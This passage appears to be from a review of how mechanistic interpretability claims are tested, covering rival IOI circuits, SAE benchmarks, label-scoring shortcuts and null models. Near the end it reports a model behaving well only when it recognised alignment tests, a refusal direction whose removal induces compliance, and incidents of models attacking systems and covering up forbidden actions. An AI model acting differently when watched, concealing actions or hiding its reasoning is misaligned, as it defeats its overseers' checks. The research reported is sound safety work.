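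Chen and colleagues call their assumptions mild, but the second is doubtful for circuits that remove about 96% of the connections, and the last already contains much of what one would want to prove. The counting argument shows that two circuits produce similar outputs, but not that either resembles the network, because two circuits that fail in the same way also fall in the same interval. The theorem therefore explains why a good circuit may have many rivals, but the evidence that good rivals exist comes from the experiments.

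### How much depends on the analyst

Rival explanations can also arise when nobody is looking for them. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined whether two competent analysts would report the same thing about one model. The work was motivated by the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic.

The study varied seven choices in finding an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, including the ablation method, the evaluation measure, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of where the behaviour is located in the network and how many components it involves.

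The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and the statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour is in the early layers and widely distributed. The second most common (28.5%) was that it is in a few components in the late layers.

Mahale then checked whether a single choice was responsible. When the evaluation measure, the most influential of the seven choices, was fixed, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. Circuit size mattered more. When the statements mentioned only the layers, and each comparison used circuits with the same number of connections, 27.1% of pairs disagreed. Under the same conditions, 38.2% of pairs of random circuits disagreed, so the search finds real information about location.

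If the circuits are different descriptions of the same mechanism, they should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of the sentences, which is almost exactly what their accuracies would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

Many of the circuits were poor, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. A third had only ten connections, and average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size. The rule for accepting a circuit depended on the evaluation measure, and over half the accepted circuits were judged by how much damage removing them did, which doesn't test whether a circuit works alone. The study shows that published methods can yield contradictory statements, but many of the circuits behind those statements would fail a sufficiency test. The study also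 covers only one model and one task, though Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M.

### Variation from the data

Two analysts who use the same settings can still get different circuits if they use different examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result. A connection's importance is its average effect over all inputs of the relevant kind, which researchers estimate from the inputs they have.

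The paper resampled each dataset 100 times and repeated the search, using three tasks and three models with up to about a billion parameters. It also varied the prompts and the method. Instability arose at three stages:

- Even the exact effect of a connection varied widely from one input to another.
- The fast approximations that most searches use added further error.
- Turning average scores into a yes-or-no decision about each connection magnified small differences.

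Suppose the last stage uses a cut-off of 0.50. If two connections score 0.51 and 0.49 in one sample, and 0.49 and 0.51 in another, the selected connection changes even though the estimates have barely moved. Méloux and colleagues recommend routine resampling and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap.

More data can reduce this kind of variation, but it can't help a researcher choose between A and B in the OR network. Both problems produce circuits that differ between runs, so a researcher can't tell from low overlap alone which problem they have.

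### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Bayat Makou and colleagues give the strongest evidence that different circuits can reflect the same computation. They found 75 circuits for the copying task, using prompts with rarer or more common tokens. Average overlap between circuits ranged from 79% in the smallest Pythia model to 37% in the largest. Even repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency gave different circuits.

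If the model used a separate mechanism for rare tokens, the connections found only with rare tokens should improve performance mainly on those tokens. The researchers added connections found at only one frequency to the core that all the circuits shared. This improved performance on other frequencies by 81% to 97% as much as on the frequency where the connections were found. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared under most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between prompts with rare and common tokens also suggested that the model represents both kinds of token interchangeably.

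A method that never detects differences would give the same results, so the tests were also run on small transformers trained on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required recalling a memorised answer. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules used different groups of components, and the tests correctly found different mechanisms.

These results show that low overlap between circuits is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. They don't show that all rival circuits are equivalent, because the prompts differed only in token frequency and the same search method found every circuit. The study also did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

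### What a stability guarantee covers

Another response is to keep only the parts of a circuit that survive changes to the data. *Certified Circuits* repeats a search 1,000 times, randomly deleting examples each time. The method includes a component if it appears in a large enough share of the runs and excludes it if it is absent from a large enough share. It makes no decision about the remaining components and leaves them out too.

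The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, these decisions to include or exclude would stay the same after any *r* additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset. If τ is the required share of runs and *p* is the probability of deleting each example, then

*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down

With the paper's usual settings for image classifiers, τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. Higher deletion rates allow more changes, up to 59 in the paper's experiments, but require larger datasets.

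This deals with variation from the data but doesn't establish uniqueness. In the OR network, a search that removes unneeded nodes in a fixed order keeps the same node every time, but the choice of order determines whether the guarantee applies to {A} or {B}.

### Whether several explanations can be true

Some researchers doubt that uniqueness is a reasonable goal. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* cites the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics as theories that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control the network, and two explanations can both do that.

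*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the explanations their evidence can't distinguish between, instead of picking one. Even someone who believes the network implements a single true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the other explanations.

Rival circuits don't undermine the claim that a circuit can perform a task, but they are a serious objection to calling it the mechanism that the network uses. In the OR network, A alone can produce the output under zero ablation, and so can B. But "the network computes its output through A" is false as a full account, and so is the same claim about B.

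## Where the tests disagree

The table applies the tests to five explanations from earlier sections. The verdicts on completeness and minimality assume zero ablation. "Every part can matter" is Wang and colleagues' minimality test. An explanation is subset-minimal if it is sufficient and no smaller part of it is sufficient. The last two columns show whether the explanation is enough to rebuild the activations, and whether a newly trained read-out can do the task from it.

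| Explanation | Sufficient (zero ablation) | Sufficient (resampling) | Complete | Every part can matter | Subset-minimal | Reconstruction | Retrained read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} in the OR network | yes | no (0.75) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {A, B} in the OR network | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| {A, +1, −1} in the cancelling-pair network | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
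| Dictionary with random frozen directions | – | – | – | – | – | partly (explains about two-thirds as much variance as when trained) | nearly (0.69, against 0.72 when trained) |
| P and Q, when the network uses only R = P XOR Q | no | no | no | no | no | partly (two of three bits) | yes |

The dashes mark tests that need a circuit for a particular task, which a dictionary alone does not provide.

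The tests give the circuits {A, B} and {A, +1, −1} the same results in every column, although B is a working second route and the two constants do nothing useful. Telling the circuits apart requires a different ablation, such as resampling.

Completeness and subset-minimality can conflict, as the rows for the OR network show. The same conflict arises in GPT-2 small, where the condensed IOI circuit left out three of the eight documented backup heads. A method that prunes more tends to lose more backups.

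Squared reconstruction error weights a feature by how often and how strongly it is active, while a causal test weights it by its effect on the output. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built circuits for subject-verb agreement from SAE features and the SAEs' reconstruction errors. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely damaged performance, so what the SAEs failed to reconstruct there mattered a great deal for this task. Removing the errors in attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

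Retraining tests what information is present, while ablation tests what the network uses. A flexible read-out can calculate one quantity from two others even if the network never does. Random directions can also pass a read-out test. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of dictionary entries, some will match a concept by chance.

### Networks with known circuits

To find out which tests they can trust, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know. Tracr produces such networks by compiling programs written in a simple language into transformer weights. However, most of these networks' weights and activations are zero, and none of their features are in superposition.

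Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to make more realistic networks by training them to follow a known circuit. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. They assign each step of the program to a component and train the network to meet three conditions:

- The network gives the right output.
- Swapping an assigned component's activation with its value on another input changes the output as the program predicts.
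- Swapping the activation of any other component leaves the output unchanged.

Without the third condition, components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. Even with this condition, a component outside the circuit can contribute a constant, like the +1 node in the cancelling-pair network. When Gupta and colleagues tested the trained networks, only components in the known circuit affected the output under mean ablation, but other components also did under zero ablation. The "known" circuit is therefore the right answer only for some ablations, as Miller and colleagues also found for a compiled network.

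Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare five search methods. ACDC was the best at identifying the true connections, and EAP with integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps, was statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain EAP did poorly. ACDC was also clearly better than subnetwork probing, a method that learns which parts to switch off. In an earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, neither of those two methods was clearly better.

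### Sufficiency scores and true circuits

*MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), scores search methods on four ordinary language models and on one network trained to follow a known IOI circuit. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

For the ordinary models, they find circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. If *f*(*k*) is the sufficiency of the circuit that contains a share *k* of the connections, on the same scale that Arora and colleagues use, their two measures are

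performance = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*

distance = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

A circuit that outperforms the network scores better on the first measure but worse on the second. For the network with a known circuit, the reported score is instead the probability that a method ranks a random true connection above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

EAP with integrated gradients did best overall on the ordinary models, but the two kinds of score sometimes disagreed sharply. Exact patching, which measures each connection's effect directly instead of estimating it from gradients, had the lowest distance on IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02, compared with 0.75 for random circuits). On the network with the known circuit, it scored only 0.28, worse than guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest its results were uneven because they ran this slow method on fewer examples and because testing each connection separately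 may not predict the effect of removing several together.

The ablation used in the search also mattered. In GPT-2 small, EAP had a distance of 0.03 when it searched with activations from altered inputs and 0.28 when it searched with averages. Against the known circuit, averages did slightly better, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.73. The benchmark's sufficiency test uses activations from altered inputs, so it favours searches that do the same. These comparisons show that a method's rank on one network may not carry over to another, but because they involve different networks, they cannot show how well sufficiency predicts whether a circuit is correct in either one.

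A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can locate a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. It scores them mainly by interchange intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search did best overall. On grade-school science questions, it averaged 76% across layers for the answer's position in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 63% for individual activation coordinates and 54% for SAE features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than these coordinates, which they call neurons.

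Marks and colleagues had tested sufficiency and reached a more favourable verdict on SAE features. On verb agreement, about 100 features reproduced most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 reproduced most of Gemma-2-2B's. Reproducing half the performance took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. The comparison is biased towards the features, because their circuits also included error nodes, each of which can carry a whole vector of activity that the features don't explain. Arora and colleagues later closed the gap by using neurons inside the MLPs and a different search method.

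*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams in a public competition based on the benchmark improved on the earlier circuit results by combining methods and by regularisation. Low-dimensional and non-linear projections also improved results in locating variables. Gains from the non-linear projections need to be checked against an untrained network, as do gains from any other flexible map.

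### A language model with known neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a testbed that processes ordinary language, a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at each token position, so the MLP's output is a sum of at most eight known vectors. SAEs are designed to recover this kind of structure.

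An SAE and a transcoder trained on one of these MLPs were both given the correct number of entries and the correct limit on active ones. The SAE's normalised reconstruction error was only 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest match in the dictionary was 0.465. The transcoder's error was 0.01 and its similarity was 0.709. A low error was therefore a poor guide to how many of the vectors were right. Error was still fairly good for ranking dictionaries, since those with lower errors usually had more accurate vectors across the ten reported combinations of method and sparsity setting.

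They also looked for circuits on individual prompts, by adding neurons until the circuit gave the right word at least 95% of its normal probability with all other neurons set to zero. For 14 of 15 additional prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, and the median was 12. Sufficiency and necessity often came apart:

- For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons gave "mirror" 96% of its normal probability. Removing them from the intact model still left 91%, which suggests that other routes lead to the same word, as in the OR network.
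- For "He washed his hands before sitting at the dinner", removing four neurons cut the probability of "table" by at least 80%, but reproducing the prediction took 19.

Marks and colleagues saw the second pattern in ordinary models, where removing a few features destroyed performance that took hundreds of features to reproduce.

The new testbed has known neurons but no known circuits, so it cannot be used to check whether the 12-neuron circuits are correct. Its neurons are also presumed, but not proven, to be the right units. The supporting evidence is that descriptions of the neurons predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

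### Whether one dictionary score predicts another

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 SAEs on eight measures, including loss recovered, absorption, probing and causal editing. The Matryoshka design, which requires the first entries of a dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest, was best on five measures in the usual range of sparsity, but it was worse than TopK and BatchTopK at reconstruction. Larger dictionaries generally reconstructed activations better and had more readable features, but for most designs they also had more absorption.

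Two of the measures, both new, were meant to show whether a small set of features captures a concept completely. The first, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that relies on an irrelevant property, such as gender when predicting a profession. It ablates the features most associated with that property and checks whether the classifier improves. The second, targeted probe perturbation, ablates the features for one category and checks whether only that category's classifier gets worse.

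Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that both measures were unreliable. In the main check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data with 16,384 known features, then calculated the rank correlation between their benchmark scores and how well their directions matched the true ones.

- Probing did fairly well, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for most tasks that involved features the SAEs had room to learn. But it could not separate the better dictionaries on easy tasks, where nearly all of them were over 99% accurate.
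- Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65 when it ablated ten features and −0.64 when it ablated 500. Even with ten, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.
- Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 with ten features.

On Gemma-2-2B, scores on both failed measures fell during training with 500 features ablated, so less-trained SAEs scored higher. This weakens the case for the Matryoshka design, since these measures account for two of its five wins.

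Chanin also tested whether different measures rank SAEs similarly. The average correlation between rankings was 0.44 across four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 across four variants of the Matryoshka design. A researcher can therefore use one score as a rough guide to another when the SAEs differ greatly, but not when they are similar.

The synthetic data came from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). In that paper's own tests, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose active features one after another, reconstructed the data well but matched the true features poorly. They lowered their error by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning those features. Korznikov and colleagues had found Matryoshka SAEs worst on the same benchmark, but they allowed only 20 active features per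 input, while the data had 34 on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that Matryoshka SAEs did badly when few active features were allowed, apparently because many dictionary entries never became active.

### Whether these networks resemble ordinary ones

Results from built or specially trained networks may not apply to ordinary ones. The InterpBench transformers each perform a single task, and the synthetic features are linear by design. Gupta and colleagues show that these transformers have more natural weights than compiled networks do, and that they respond more like ordinarily trained networks when the parts ACDC rejects are removed. But they accept that results may differ for large models.

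They reply that a method that fails in these simple cases cannot be trusted in harder ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly call their benchmark a lower bound, because it satisfies the assumptions SAEs depend on. On this view, a method that passes still needs further testing.

This is a good reply as long as the failure does not come from how the network was made. Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in their trained networks, which could explain why plain EAP did badly there, and EAP did well on GPT-2 small in the later benchmark. Results can also vary between synthetic datasets. When Chanin changed the design of the synthetic data within reasonable limits, the correlation for spurious correlation removal ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. The case against spurious correlation removal is stronger than the one against EAP because spurious correlation removal also failed on an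 ordinary language model.

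## What evidence would justify saying "we found the concepts"

Researchers who train a dictionary and label its features may want to claim that they have found the network's concepts. This claim combines five premises, so no single test can support it. For each premise, the table gives the relevant test, the strongest objection, and the weaker claim that remains if the premise fails. A "variable" is any unit the explanation names, such as a feature, a neuron or an attention head.

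| Premise | Test | Strongest objection | Weaker claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The variables are sufficient for the behaviour | Ablate everything else, or run the network on the reconstruction | The score depends on the ablation, and an average hides failures on individual inputs | These variables contribute to the behaviour |
| Nothing the network uses is missing | Search for knockouts that affect the explanation and the network differently | Nobody can check every knockout, and dormant backups are hard to find | These variables can produce the behaviour |
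| The network uses each variable | Change the variable inside the intact network and compare the output with a prediction | The change may simply disrupt the network | The information is present in the activations |
| No materially different set does as well | Search for rivals, and repeat the analysis with other data, seeds and methods | A failed search does not prove that no rival exists | This is one of several explanations that fit |
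| The labels predict what the variables do on new inputs | Predict activations and the effects of interventions from the labels alone | A scorer may do well without using the label | These variables matter, but their meaning is unknown |

An explanation can satisfy some premises and fail others. In the OR network, "A copies X" passes a sufficiency test with zero ablation and describes A correctly. But it omits B, and "B copies X" does equally well. The explanation "A and B both copy X" satisfies all five premises if the tests include changes to single nodes. None of the premises requires the smallest set of variables, because that requirement can conflict with completeness.

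The premises are much harder to establish for a dictionary than for a circuit, because a claim about "the network's concepts" covers far more than one task. Researchers who have tested a dictionary on only a few tasks can make the claim more defensible by naming those tasks in it.

### Information that is readable but unused

A common way to look for a concept is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it or even that training put it there. Karvonen and colleagues found that probes were 94% accurate on the residual stream of a trained model and 84% accurate on that of a model with random weights, so much of what the probes could read was available before training.

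To show that the network uses a variable, researchers have to intervene on it. The intervention should also have the specific effect that the explanation predicts, since almost any large change can make a network perform worse. In Yavuz's experiments on two-step questions, even inserting activations from unrelated questions greatly reduced the right answer's lead.

### How researchers score labels

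A feature's label may be wrong even if the network uses the feature. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common test is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the label fits them. Labels that are too broad or too narrow can pass this test.

Suppose a feature is active only on the 100 texts about dogs in a collection of 10,000, and most active on the 20 about poodles. If raters see only the ten strongest examples, the labels "poodles", "dogs" and "animals" all get perfect scores. A better measure is intersection over union, which divides the number of texts where the label applies and the feature is active by the number where the label applies, the feature is active, or both. "Dogs" scores 1 and "poodles" scores 20/100 = 0.2. If 1,000 texts mention animals, "animals" scores 100/1,000 = 0.1. The drawback is that someone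 has to record which texts each label applies to.

Language models can do much of this work. Heap and colleagues describe three ways to test a label with existing text:

- Simulation: a model reads the label and predicts the feature's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.
- Detection: a model uses the label to identify which passages activate the feature.
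- Fuzzing: a model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.

A simulation score can be perfect even when the predicted strengths are wrong, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Predictions of 0, 1 and 0 correlate perfectly with activations of 0, 10 and 0.

Other tests generate new text. For its input score, *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write five texts that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, then compares their activations. Tigges and colleagues also generated text from their own descriptions, and it activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons, but it doesn't show that they cover everything that does. For instance, text about poodles would strongly activate the dog feature in the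 example above.

These tests concern only what activates a feature. A label such as "mentions of Texas" may predict when the feature activates without predicting its effect on the output, for example making "Austin" more likely. For its output score, *SAEExplainer* strengthens the feature while the network generates text, then compares the result with text influenced by random features. Both kinds of evidence are needed to show that a label predicts how a feature behaves.

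### High scores without reading the label

A high score can also come from clues in the test itself. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such clues in public data, including fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their labels and scores.

When a feature is active in a passage, the software behind these tests marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's highest. When the feature is inactive, the software marks a fixed number of tokens, based on the average number of active tokens in the passages where it is active. Many active tokens fall below the 30% cut-off, so passages where the feature is inactive have more marks on average (3.6 compared with 1.9).

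A rule that uses the fixed number can therefore identify most passages by counting marks, without reading the label or the text. The table compares such rules with language models that read the labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on active and inactive passages.

| Test data | What the rule uses | Measure | Rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 small | number of marks | balanced accuracy | 0.969 | 0.838 |
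| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma-2-2B | number of marks | balanced accuracy | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| OpenAI simulation, GPT-2 XL | order of passages in the file | correlation | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The rule in the first two rows has an advantage because it uses a fixed number that a scorer wouldn't normally know. Chen therefore tested a rule that uses only the marks visible in each set of passages. On 500 new features in GPT-2 small, this second rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The comparison for Gemma-2-2B was inconclusive, with only 27 sets of results.

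A token's position can be another clue in simulation tests. Neuronpedia's passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the highest activation, so the ninth token was the peak in 91.3% of the passages that activated a feature. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for all others gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the actual activations. If a feature were active only on the ninth token, and always equally strongly, this rule would score exactly 1.

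Chen found no evidence that the language models were counting marks or that the clues change which features score higher, so published comparisons between dictionaries may be right. But a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label can score 0.969.

Chen proposes a stricter criterion. Let S be the best score that any of a chosen set of label-free rules achieves on the same test. The score is evidence for the label only if

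score with the right label > S

score with a shuffled label ≤ S

A fairer test also suggests that labels contain information about activations. Chen cut passages at random positions and had a commercial model predict the activations. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it saw the right labels, and 0.013 when it saw shuffled ones. This is better evidence than the higher scores on Neuronpedia's passages, although at a correlation of 0.331 the labels still leave much unpredicted.

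A label can pass this test and still describe something that didn't come from training, since SAEs also find readable features in random networks. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs for a trained model had only slightly better label scores than SAEs for a random one, although the trained model's SAEs did much better on probing for known concepts. Researchers therefore need to compare label scores with those from a random network as well as with label-free rules.

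### Completeness relative to a contrast

Philosophers of science have debated what makes an explanation of a mechanism complete. In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Carl Craver and David Kaplan define completeness relative to a contrast, such as why P happens rather than P′. A complete explanation includes all the factors relevant to this difference, and only those. They reject the view that more detail always improves an explanation, which would make a list of every molecule the best explanation of a cell.

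Applied to the IOI task, this definition means that one circuit can be complete for one question and incomplete for another:

- Why "Mary" rather than "John"? The explanation can leave out whatever makes GPT-2 small produce a name at all.
- Why "Mary" rather than "the"? Now it has to include those parts.
- Why does the network choose the wrong name on one sentence and the right name on another? The heads that carry information about the object become relevant.
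- Why does the network still work after losing its name movers? The backups become relevant.

The choice of ablation affects what the circuit has to explain, so researchers who claim completeness should state which contrast they are explaining and use an ablation that fits it. This makes the claim precise, but it doesn't show that they have found every relevant factor.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

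*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many parts of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some tests came out positive by chance.

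The paper reproduces the mistake using 300 sentences from film reviews and a version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Some patterns in the activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. If researchers test 600 patterns with the usual 5% threshold, they should expect about 30 to pass by chance.

Correcting for multiple tests removes this kind of error. But a probe also predicted the reviews' sentiment from the random network's activations better than chance, and the correction may not change that result. It would be a mistake to treat the result as evidence that the network computes sentiment. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a suitable null model, a network that lacks the proposed mechanism. A fully random network can show whether a result depends on training, and a partly trained one can show whether it appears only late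 in training.

The paper calls passing this kind of check "a low bar". An explanation may beat a random network and still fit poorly, vary from sample to sample, or tie with another explanation, as {A} and {B} do in the OR network. Researchers should therefore specify the questions an explanation is meant to answer, report its remaining error and uncertainty, and check whether other explanations fit equally well. Mahale's study of IOI circuits suggests that the reported uncertainty should cover choices of method as well as data.

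By this standard, "we found the concepts" means that a particular dictionary lets us answer certain questions about the network, with a stated error, better than suitable null models do. The claim doesn't require the network to have one true list of concepts. A compact proof of the network's accuracy would be an even stricter standard.

### Audits and continuous review

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how others can check a claim. It cites two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly correct, but that their results could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

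Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticism of a paper at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines for auditors. These might include testing on random examples instead of hand-picked ones, running the method on a random network, and checking whether a feature misses cases of the concept it supposedly represents. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so readers could see which claims to reconsider if an experiment failed to replicate.

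A study could pass every item and still be wrong. Lan and colleagues write that guidelines should not be "definitive checklists of correctness". Their own formula for minimality, for example, removes one component at a time, so it can count useless parts that cancel out as necessary and both halves of a redundant pair as unnecessary. An audit can establish that researchers ran a test, but deciding whether the test supports the claim still takes judgement.

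### Success on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, argues for judging interpretability by its results on practical tasks. The company's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, comparing them by reconstruction error and sparsity. The team later thought this had slowed its progress, because it was unclear what a lower but non-zero error meant or how low the error needed to be.

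The team learned more from testing specific predictions. It had expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to work better than others on unfamiliar kinds of data, but they mostly did not. SAEs were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

The team's main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not provide a better one.

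This result was useful even though the researchers only partly understood the model. It shows that the direction affects behaviour, but not that the direction is the model's own concept of a test, or that nothing else in the model carries the same information. Success on a task can therefore justify using a method without justifying the claim that the method found the network's concepts.

Some tasks test understanding more directly. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and ask others who don't know the goal to find it. They can also test predictions that follow from an explanation, just as they can test predictions from labels. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

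Shone and Dunlap (2026) evaluated neurons by task in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons that seemed relevant to a task, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Intervening on the neurons changed models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The results show that neurons and their descriptions can be useful, but not that neurons represent what the network computes better than any other unit does.

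Optimising for a task also has risks. Google DeepMind describes a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. A forum post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that competition with simpler methods will favour whatever scores best, whether or not it improves understanding.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it is also studying models at other levels of abstraction.

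One reason to work on urgent problems first is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so researchers may miss more if they only read what a model writes. Another reason is that the team needs to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Both reasons would apply even if a full decomposition were possible, and neither lowers the standard of evidence for claiming to have achieved one.

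### A scale of claims, applied to the IOI circuit

Practical usefulness, statistical checks and audits can support different claims about the same explanation. The table lists such claims roughly from weaker to stronger, gives the minimum evidence for each, and applies them to Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Status of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| These parts affect the behaviour | Changing them changes the output, with possible backups held at their normal values | Supported: corrupting the name movers in this way lowers the logit difference by 1.16 |
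| These parts can produce the behaviour | The circuit is sufficient under a stated ablation and does better than random circuits | Supported on average: with mean ablation, the circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference |
| The parts do what the explanation describes | Interventions on new inputs have the predicted effects | Partly supported: in the full model, one such intervention has the predicted effect on 64.5% of sentence pairs |
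| Nothing is superfluous | No smaller part of the circuit does as well | Not supported: about 20% of its connections can go with little change |
| Nothing is missing | A thorough search finds no knockout that affects the circuit and the network differently | Contradicted: greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, compared with an intact logit difference of 3.56 |
| This is the mechanism | All of the above, and searches find no materially different explanation that does as well | Not established: another search found two accurate circuits that share only 4.1% of their connections |
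| These are the network's concepts | The evidence for all five premises, over a stated range of tasks, with suitable null models | Outside the circuit's scope: it describes heads for one task |

The order is only approximate, because a circuit can satisfy a stronger claim and fail a weaker one. For example, a circuit may be complete but include unnecessary connections, or may be incomplete even though the description of its parts is correct.

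Current SAEs for language models don't meet the standard in the last row, because they have reconstruction errors and their results differ between training runs. Researchers can still often support the more modest claim that a particular feature affects a particular behaviour.

The evidence for the IOI circuit justifies saying that these 26 heads reproduce most of GPT-2 small's average preference for the right name over the wrong one, on sentences from the 15 templates, with the MLPs intact and the other heads fixed at their averages. A useful next test would be to add the omitted head-position pairs that Zhang and colleagues identified, repeat the greedy search on the enlarged circuit, and check whether the gaps shrink.
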